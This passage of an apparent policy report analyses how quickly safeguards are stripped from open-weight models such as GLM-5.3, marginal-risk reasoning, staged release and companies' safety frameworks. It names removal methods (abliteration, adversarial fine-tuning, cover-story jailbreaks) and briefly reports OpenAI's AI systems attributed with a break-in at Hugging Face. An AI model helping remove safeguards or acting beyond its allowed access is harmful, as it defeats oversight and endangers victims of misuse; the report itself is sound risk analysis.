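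A model trained on filtered data needs separate forecasts for its refusals and its missing knowledge, because filtering doesn't make refusals harder to remove. Someone will probably remove them as quickly as from any other model of the same size and popularity. If the developer has thoroughly filtered out hazardous biology, there is perhaps a 5% chance that somebody will publish, within three months, a copy with that knowledge largely restored. Suitable data would be expensive, and most people who remove safeguards want to reduce refusals rather than improve the model's knowledge of biology.

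That 5% is the least certain of these figures. The strongest evidence for filtering comes from small models, and gpt-oss, the only model in the table with a documented filter for hazardous biology, may have lost too little knowledge for anyone to need to restore it. The lack of a known restored copy is also a censored observation, as with OLMo-2-32B, because few people are likely to have tried and a group that succeeded might keep quiet. If someone published a good set of training documents on the missing subject, the main obstacle would disappear and the forecast would have to rise sharply. If outside attackers with a realistic budget failed to restore the knowledge in a model as large as the leading ones, the forecast could fall below 5%.

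## What fast removal means for marginal-risk analysis

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technologies. OpenAI used this concept to argue that gpt-oss would add little to existing dangers. If a working copy of a popular model with its refusals removed is usually public within a week, an estimate of marginal risk that assumes the refusals still work will soon be wrong.

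Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step framework for marginal-risk analysis in February 2024. An analyst first names a specific threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of that harm already happens and what defences exist. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about a danger, but it can't show that open models increased it.

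In symbols, marginal risk *M* is a difference between two expected harms:

*M* = E[ *H* | release ] − E[ *H* | no release ]

*H* is the total harm of some kind over a given period, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Both terms describe a world that already has search engines, other open models and served models that people can jailbreak. *M* is negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

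The marginal risk depends heavily on the kind of harm. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because people could fine-tune an open model on pictures of a particular person and pass the tuned model to someone with no technical skill. In making the first judgement, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and they knew of no malicious user who had found flaws with an open model. That judgement needs redoing now that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks.

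The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made the same kind of comparison in its July 2024 report on open-weight models, and advised the government to monitor the models for now rather than restrict them.

Marginal-risk analysis is still in use in 2026, but most of the measurements it needs are missing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing each release with existing tools and closed models, but acknowledge that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. They work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, so a developer with a stake in open release helped write the advice. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

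### How much a two-day safeguard protects

Suppose a model stays useful for two years and a stripped copy appears two days after release. For anyone willing to use that copy, the refusals last for about 0.3% of the model's useful life. Other people may never look for a stripped copy, and for them the refusals last the whole two years.

A simple formula combines the two groups. It assumes that harm would otherwise occur at a steady rate and that refusals prevent all of it while they are in place. The share of harm prevented is then

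*c* + (1 − *c*) · *t* / *T*

where *t* is the removal interval, *T* is the model's useful life, and *c* is the share of harm that would come from casual users, meaning people who would misuse the original model but wouldn't get a stripped one.

| Removal interval | Harm prevented if *c* = 0 | Harm prevented if *c* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| 2 days | 0.3% | 30.2% |
| 20 days | 2.7% | 31.9% |
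| 180 days | 24.7% | 47.3% |

In the dated cases, safeguards were removed between one and 20 days after release, and differences within that range matter little. Almost all the protection comes from casual users, so a developer who wants credit for refusal training needs evidence about *c*, which nobody seems to have measured.

The value of *c* probably varies a lot. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users won't have the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. That matters for harms that people cause on impulse, such as a threatening message or a cruel picture of a classmate. Someone who spends months trying to make a biological weapon is unlikely to give up because the first model refused, so *c* must be close to zero for the most serious harms. It also falls as models without safeguards become easier to install or to use through a chat account.

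Assuming a steady rate of misuse probably overstates how much the safeguards prevent. In the first two days after release, few people have set up a new model or learned what it can do, so the refusals are in place when there is the least misuse to prevent.

To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, a developer should evaluate the most dangerous version of the model that a capable group could make from the weights. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's own, and note that the least skilled can download models that the most skilled have altered. They recommend unrestricted release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for the original model and for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss in roughly this way a year earlier.

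Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, developers who test only the released version underestimate the risk by more with each generation. The released version still needs its own tests, because most people will use it and it can cause harm by accident or when casual users misuse it.

### Which models count as already available

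A person who already has a stripped copy of GLM-5.2 gains from GLM-5.3 only what the newer model does better. Analysts can therefore reasonably count existing stripped models as part of the baseline, the tools that would be available without the release. But the comparison has to be like for like, because comparing a stripped new model with older ones that still refuse would exaggerate what the new one adds.

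Small increases in risk compound over repeated releases. Suppose that each release raises the yearly harm from some kind of misuse by 5%, and that everyone considers 5% acceptable. After 12 releases, the yearly harm is about 80% higher than at the start (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80), although each developer correctly reported a small increase. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, raises this problem in its 2026 edition. The 2025 edition called it a "boiling frog" scenario and advised companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of total risk before measuring marginal risk. In the example, the fifth release would exceed a limit set at 25% above the starting point.

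Fast removal raises the baseline of freely available tools sooner. If safeguards lasted a year, a new model's full abilities would become part of that baseline a year after its release. When safeguards last only a day or two, the next developer can include those abilities in the baseline almost immediately, which makes its own release look less harmful, even though the weak safeguards made the earlier release more dangerous.

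Developers can also use each other's releases to excuse their own. If two companies are about to publish equally capable models, each can say that its release changes nothing because the other's is coming anyway. Both may be right, but the capability becomes public only if at least one of them releases its model. Emad Mostaque made a version of this argument for Stable Diffusion in 2022. The argument is stronger when the rival model is already out than when the rival is still making the same calculation.

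A similar argument appeared in the debate over Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries to mean that they no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. That was in June, when GLM-5.2 was the leading open model for hacking. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February that was weaker than Mythos Preview. No open model came close to Mythos Preview until GLM-5.3 in August. Uren was right about the trend, but in June the restriction was still keeping attackers from hacking abilities that open models didn't provide.

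GLM-5.2 added no capability that a paying customer couldn't get from Opus 4.6 four months earlier. But Anthropic can see what its customers ask and ban them, while nobody sees what people do with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since users get past its safeguards too. The right baseline is therefore what a malicious user can get out of a closed model despite refusals, bans and the risk of being caught, which is much harder to estimate than a test score.

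Tse and colleagues would set a model's scrutiny by how it compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, and releases well below them would get a lighter check. This saves effort, but it has the same flaw as a moving baseline. As closed models improve, an open model with the same ability to cause harm would get a lighter check, even though it is no safer.

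They partly correct for this with fixed "red lines", outcomes that count as unacceptable whatever else is available, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They also write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Their method is a holistic judgement that includes how much harm a society can absorb, for instance through better computer security or screening of DNA orders. Considering society's defences is sensible in principle, since the same model is less dangerous where defences are better. But a holistic judgement also makes it easy for a developer to conclude that its model is acceptable and hard for outsiders to check that conclusion.

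### "You can find it with a search engine"

The most common baseline for marginal risk is the internet. The argument is that a model that stops refusing adds no risk if a search engine returns the same instructions. Tech Against Terrorism tested this in a pilot that Hadley described in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026).

The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single question with no follow-up or jailbreak, so a persistent user would probably get more help. The testers phrased requests with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as research. They also had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded the difference between the models' responses and the search results.

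According to Hadley, about a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

This is reasonable evidence against the search-engine argument as a general rule, but weaker evidence about how much people gain. Each model answered about 90 questions, so one that went beyond public information "at least once" may have done so rarely, and a better search would have made that harder to do. The graders also assessed texts, not what people managed to do with them. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to language models did not significantly improve access to information for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Models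 have improved greatly since, so those results are of little use in judging current ones, but an attacker still has to do the practical work.

Hadley replies that the search-engine argument is based on the idea of one decisive piece of information, and that a model can also help by refining a plan, settling a doubt or taking an isolated person seriously over a long conversation. The pilot used single questions, so it didn't measure this.

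The pilot is limited evidence about the effect of removing safeguards, because refusal training often failed even in models that still had it. Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But at least 13 models with their safeguards in place also went beyond public information. Across all the models, compliance was 17% when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42% when it claimed to be research.

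If those averages include the stripped models, and every model got the same number of questions, the other 25 complied about 11% and 38% of the time. Stripping therefore helps an attacker who is open about the purpose much more than one who is willing to lie about it. Assuming that refusals stop every harmful request would overstate both the protection they gave before removal and the harm that removal adds.

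The most important comparison would be between each stripped model's answers, those of its unaltered version, and the web search. Hadley says the pilot tested the stripped models against their standard counterparts, but he doesn't report the counterparts' scores separately or say how many of the stripped models' answers went beyond public information. With those figures, an analyst could separate what removing the safeguards adds from what releasing the model adds.

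### Evidence of real harm

The clearest evidence concerns fake intimate images. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used open models to make such images of identifiable victims. An earlier Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, but open models made it easier to target a particular person, and anyone with a laptop could run them. Removing a safeguard was only a small part of this, because Stable Diffusion's filter was easy to switch off and much of the added harm came from fine-tuning on photographs of the victim.

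Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 violent plots or attacks in which someone used AI as a practical assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say that any of the tools was a model with its safeguards removed. The record also doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, which is needed to assess marginal risk. Hadley adds that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so cases involving the newest models wouldn't appear yet.

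Much of the public evidence on hacking is about interest and capability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. They apparently didn't need a copy with its safeguards removed. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that open models let attackers search for unknown flaws without anyone noticing, and let fraudsters keep up long, convincing relationships with their victims with little human supervision. Both uses are plausible and would be hard to detect.

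Providers can detect and report misuse of models they host, but not of weights that users have downloaded. Documented cases of misuse will therefore overrepresent closed models. There would likely be few documented cases involving open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed, whether the harm from those models is small or fairly large.

Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, drew a stronger conclusion from the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3. In an early October post, he argued that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. In his view, people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction that was on course to be proved wrong.

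The lack of reported attacks is strong evidence that none occurred only if outsiders would usually trace such attacks to the model. Suppose someone initially thought it 50% likely that criminals had used GLM-5.3 in at least one serious attack by then. The lack of reports lowers that estimate to about 47% if investigators would have publicly identified the model in one case in ten, and to about 17% if they would have done so in eight cases in ten. The true rate is unknown, but it is probably closer to one in ten for a model that runs on private machines, especially within six weeks.

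Lambert's argument is much stronger against predictions of disaster. People would notice widespread failures of banks or power grids even if no one could identify the model behind them. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nothing on that scale had followed the release of GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers comparable. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but only weak evidence against a moderate rise in thefts and intrusions.

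Lambert (2026) became less confident after events in late October, when a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws became known as "Black October" and news broke of a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly overhaul of how the industry maintains software.

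The disclosures are inconclusive. Defenders disclose flaws to get them fixed, so a surge may partly reflect successful defence, and attackers and defenders had closed models as well as GLM-5.3. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Lambert gives the example of a Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. Like the browser attack in Anthropic's study, it took files through a malicious web page. A criminal would still have to put up such a page and get people to visit it before the browser's makers fixed the flaw.

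### Counting the benefits

Some benefits belong in the formula because they reduce harm. For example, Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in after commercial models' guardrails hindered the work. The case also complicates the idea that closed models are the safe alternative, because Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attribute the attack to OpenAI's own AI systems.

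Z.ai's reported use of GLM-5.3 to find software flaws may also have reduced harm, but it happened before the company published the model's weights. It shows how the model can help defenders. Publishing the weights adds to that benefit only when other people find flaws with their own copies and fix them before attackers use them.

Other benefits of open weights don't reduce misuse and should be counted separately. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, and so does anyone who wants to repeat an experiment after a company has retired the hosted model used in it. Other benefits of this kind include private use, for instance in hospitals, and adaptation to minority languages. Despite his warnings, Hadley calls the arrival of highly capable open models a considerable good.

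These benefits should be measured at the margin too. If an older open model already serves a hospital well, the new release adds only its improvement over that model. An analyst who counts all the benefits of open models, but only the extra harm from the latest one, will nearly always favour release. Tse and colleagues partly avoid this mistake. They list the benefits of openness at length, but say that the list doesn't determine whether a particular model's weights should be published.

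Even a complete estimate of *M* wouldn't be enough to make the decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks and doesn't cover unforeseen dangers. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. For example, a start-up saves money on software, while a fraud victim may never have heard of the model. Bengio and colleagues think that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

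Fast removal affects the harms of a release more than its benefits. Refusals prevent at least some of the harms, but most of the benefits don't depend on them, and some legitimate users, such as security staff, are better off without them. If a model could cause grave harm once its safeguards are removed, its developer therefore has to show that the benefits justify that harm, while assuming that refusal training does little beyond restraining casual users.

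## What staged release can still achieve

A developer can't count on refusal training once a model's weights are public, but it can still use the time before publishing them. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps and uses what it learns at each step to decide on the next. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019 and documented the process in detail.

### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI made four versions, and in February 2019 it published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It published the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain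 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the delay gave OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next. They also hoped the public would meanwhile become more sceptical of what it read.

The delay produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University showed people hand-picked fake news stories that GPT-2 had written. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real New York Times articles. The full model's stories were little more credible than those of the version before it, which made the full model easier to justify publishing. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. Its staff watched public forums and saw people discussing misuse, but few seemed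 to have the skill or plans to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals.

GPT-2 had no refusals to remove, but one partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested how users could modify it. The institute fine-tuned the model on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the nuances of each ideology.

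Meanwhile, students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 in August, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich had planned to publish one too but decided against it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI accepted that secrecy would not stop a motivated group, since it had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions. It expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill.

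### What lasts after publication

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can look for flaws, watch how people try to misuse it, warn the makers of vulnerable software and, if necessary, cancel the open release. It can also let testers fine-tune a hosted copy. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open release would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Such fine-tuning is probably the closest a staged release can come to testing how people would remove the safeguards, and the developer can delete the altered copies afterwards.

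Some technical arrangements fall between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer can split the model between the user's machine and a server, but if the hidden part is small, attackers can easily reconstruct it. A developer can also encrypt the model so that it runs only on approved inputs, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, which are far too small for this purpose.

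Most fixes a developer makes to the model during a stage do nothing to restrain a copy whose safeguards have been removed. A better filter stays on the developer's servers, and whoever removes the old refusal training will also remove the new. The lasting gains are mostly outside the model, such as patches for software flaws that users have already installed. A developer can also reduce a dangerous ability before publication, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or decide not to publish.

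A leak can end the limited-access stage early. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked while Stability AI was still widening access, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites as a reason to plan for leaks from the start. The same paper estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. By comparison, Moonshot served Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights, and Z.ai served GLM-5.3 for 14.

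### Adding up the defenders' time

A simple sum gives the time that defenders have between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and the first stripped model that has it:

*D* = *L* + *W* + *R*

*L* is the lag between a closed model's release and the launch of a similarly capable model by an open-weight developer. *W* is the wait between that launch and the publication of the weights, and *R* is the removal interval.

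For hacking, the count can start on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

| Part of the sum | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag (*L*) | Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GLM-5.3 launched, 14 August | 129 |
| Wait for weights (*W*) | GLM-5.3 launched, 14 August | Weights announced, 28 August | 14 |
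| Removal interval (*R*) | Weights announced, 28 August | Stripped copy listed, 29 August | 1 |
| Total (*D*) | 7 April | 29 August | 144 |

The lag accounted for 90% of the time, Z.ai's delay for 10% and the refusals for less than 1%. If the refusals had lasted 20 days, as Llama 3's may have, they would have accounted for only 12% of a slightly longer total. Even one day overstates how long the refusals held against hacking requests, because a false cover story often got past GLM-5.3's refusals before anyone altered the model.

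Z.ai could choose only the 14-day period, because the lag depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. The lag most helps defenders who can use the closed model in the meantime.

The total also depends on whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test, the two were about equally good at completing attacks on Chrome. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, while Mythos Preview scores 165. On that index, no open model had caught up by 23 October, 199 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

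### Is a lag of four months typical?

Other estimates for hacking are similar. In July, AISI found that leading open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a lag of about four months. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

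Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months looks longer mainly because it counts back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's launch. The closed models with the nearest scores came out in March and April, roughly four to five months before that launch. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June, and K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November.

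The lag in general ability is sometimes much shorter. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time between the release of the first public closed model with a given score and the release of the weights of an open model with the same score. The lag was 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, released in December, but only 64 days for K3.1 Pro.

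Those 64 days include the 11 between K3.1 Pro's announcement and the publication of its weights on 4 November. Within seven days of publication, somebody was advertising a copy with its safeguards removed. If that copy worked, the total is at most 71 days, and the 11-day wait is 15% of that. If the lag for hacking became as short, a developer's decision to delay publishing weights would matter more than it did with GLM-5.3.

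These figures may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This probably affects Raschka's figures more than AISI's, since AISI uses its own hacking tasks. However, private tests can exaggerate the gap if testers use an outside host that runs the open model badly.

### Whether fixes arrive in time

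Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Fasano and colleagues report how many flaws Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview, but that number doesn't measure how many people were protected by August.

Suppose a partner found a flaw 60 days after the announcement, the software's maintainers took 45 days to fix it, and most users installed the fix within another 30. Those users would be protected by day 135, nine days before the stripped copy of GLM-5.3 appeared. Without Z.ai's two-week wait, the copy would have appeared on day 130, five days before they were protected. A short delay can help when fixes are nearly ready, but it would not help with a flaw that a partner found on day 120, or with a machine that nobody updates.

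Publishing a fix can also create a risk, because attackers can see from the change where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Firefox users can therefore be in danger as soon as a fix becomes public, even if defenders found the flaw months before any criminal did.

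People disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. Each view is plausible for some organisations. Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines during an attack, which few hospitals could do.

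### Who should get access first

Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, then published the weights for everyone. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access more permanently by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. Most models could remain open. If a model is above a set danger threshold but valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

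| Kind of access | Who gets it | Can the developer still withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, vetted partners | Chosen security groups | Yes |
| Sandbox | A wider group of researchers and developers | Yes |
| Verified download | Researchers with checked credentials | Only if nobody leaks it |
| Release after passing tests | Everyone, once the model passes | Only before release |

Verified downloads are the weakest part of the proposal. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, and the weights were on BitTorrent within about a week. Medical data can leak too, but a leaked AI model is immediately useful to far more people. The sandbox is much safer, though researchers who need to examine or alter the weights directly would get less from it.

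Releasing a model only if it passes certain tests addresses the danger more directly, provided someone sets the passing threshold beforehand. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead work on thresholds and test methods, because one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### The case against waiting

A delay favours large companies with early access, which can fix their own products first, while a volunteer who maintains a small program waits with everyone else. Partners may also be reluctant to criticise a developer that can end their access. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners required them to send OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher and to get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that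 a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering results. That would help auditors stay independent, but small teams would still need funding for their time and computing.

Rivals may also publish first, as the Brown students did. How much this weakens the case for waiting depends on what they publish. Kimi K3 was already public when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, and the two were about equal in general ability. But GLM-5.3 was much better at building attacks, so Z.ai's two-week delay held back an ability that other open models didn't offer. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should concentrate less on restricting models and more on securing systems. But securing systems takes time, and delaying a release provides some of the time needed.

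Staged release also delays outside research. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1's weights with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best. Losing two weeks of such work is a small loss, but a permanent restriction would be a much larger one. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

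### What should stop a release

GPT-2, Stable Diffusion, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all eventually became public. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai had some reason to discount a competitor's warning and went ahead with the release, but it doesn't seem to have said what evidence would have changed its mind.

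The most important evidence would come from testing a copy of the model after the developer has removed its safeguards. If that copy exceeds a danger limit that the developer published before the stage began, the release should stop, no matter how well the original model refuses harmful requests. Two weeks is long enough for at least the first part of this test, since Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards in about three days on one server. Training the copy to be more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would take longer.

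If partners have used the model to find serious flaws in widely used software, the developer should delay the release, though not necessarily cancel it, until most users have the fixes. The developer can stop waiting sooner if a model with the same ability, stripped of its safeguards, is already public, because waiting no longer helps. A rival's announcement that it plans to publish such a model isn't a reason to stop waiting, since the rival may also be waiting.

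Serious misuse of the hosted model should stop a release too, because the developer could not block those users once the weights are out. A lack of misuse is much weaker evidence. If detectable serious attempts occurred at random about once every 90 days, there would be an 86% chance of none during a two-week stage. Criminals who know the weights will be released also have good reason to wait for them.

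Someone other than the developer should judge whether the results meet the limit, since the developer has usually announced a release date and has customers waiting. If the tests aren't finished by that date, the developer should extend the stage, because it can still publish a month later but can't take the weights back once they are published.

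## What safety frameworks and laws assume about lasting safeguards

Several large AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. These frontier safety frameworks became common after a May 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, in which the company must apply certain safeguards if a model's tested abilities cross a set threshold, usually in weapons or hacking.

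Under most frameworks, the company estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, then how much of that danger remains with them. Fast removal doesn't affect the first estimate, but the second can be much too low if the company counts on refusal training that someone will strip out within days.

### Meta

Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, Meta rates a model's danger using tests that it usually runs before adding safeguards. A "high" rating means releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group with modest skills make a known biological weapon. Meta may release such a model only with validated safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to the lowest rating, "moderate or lower". Meta applies the same standards to open, hosted and closed models.

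When Meta is considering an open release, it trains the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. It also judges the safeguards against attackers who can change the model's behaviour "through continued training". If that training removes the model's refusals, the risk rating should stay high and Meta should keep the weights private.

However, a narrow reading of the rule would exclude abliteration, the most common way to remove a model's safeguards, because it involves no continued training. Meta would presumably include it, since the company says it wants to consider realistic attackers rather than a fixed list of techniques.

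Meta's example pass mark for biology has a similar problem. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. If those attacks are all jailbreak prompts, a model could pass and still lose its refusals the day after release. If they include changes to the weights, hardly any current model would be likely to pass, judging by how rarely copies with their safeguards removed refuse in other tests.

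The 2026 revision also changed the consequence of a high rating from "Do not release" in the 2025 version to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta lowered the threshold for a high rating at the same time, so more models should receive one. This seems a reasonable trade for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the release decision now depends on whether Meta is right about how long its safeguards will last.

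### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and for fine-tuning that version if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The gpt-oss tests followed this approach. Publishing the weights of a model that OpenAI already hosts can require a new review, because the earlier safety reports may no longer apply.

If a model reaches the "High" level, the company's Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI lists three arguments that could support such a judgement about malicious users:

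- They can't get the dangerous ability out of the model.
- Monitoring would stop them before they did too much harm.
- Only trustworthy people have access.

Once the weights are public, the only argument OpenAI can still make is that attackers can't extract the ability. Its examples of evidence for this mostly concern jailbreaks, such as jailbreak bounty results, and none mentions editing the weights. They do include filtering the training data, the safeguard most likely to survive. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the group could also ask for a test of whether the safeguards can be removed. Because gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold, its release didn't settle whether OpenAI would consider refusal training sufficient for a more dangerous open model.

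If the group isn't satisfied, it can ask for more evidence or recommend a different kind of deployment. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, but the company's board can reverse it.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition would be hard to meet with an open-weight model, because if people can remove the safeguards from both models in a day, neither is meaningfully better protected.

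These rules are changing. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a model called Astra had come close to "Critical", the framework's top level, for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met that level. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That kind of monitoring works only on machines that OpenAI controls, so at the most dangerous level the company relies partly on a safeguard that no open-weight model can have.

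### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "inherent risk", assessed without safeguards, from "residual risk", which remains with them. To decide whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and what comparable public models already offer. If those models are about as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

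These criteria for accepting risk don't include testing whether someone could remove the safeguards from published weights. Such a test could still be part of the general question of how well the safeguards work, but the company hasn't committed to one there.

Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to protect dangerous models' weights against theft, but the company can set that requirement aside if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Some exception is unavoidable, since guarding weights that anyone may download is pointless. But this one is broad, and the company alone decides when it applies. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because an open release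 can't be reversed if the critics turn out to be right.

Gemma 4 came out two weeks before this version of the framework, so its release isn't evidence of how Google DeepMind applies the current text.

### Z.ai's joint recommendations

The framework by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai addresses the removal of safeguards most directly. They call testing a model's worst-case abilities under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open release, and they want developers to consider other changes too, including weight edits and merging with other models. They would also set a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for a hosted one with the same abilities, because more people can alter the open-weight model and nobody can monitor what they do.

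A model then falls into one of three zones. Green allows full publication, yellow allows only a restricted or staged release, and red suspends the release until the developer has evaluated the model again. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can do little itself and has to depend on others, such as hosting sites.

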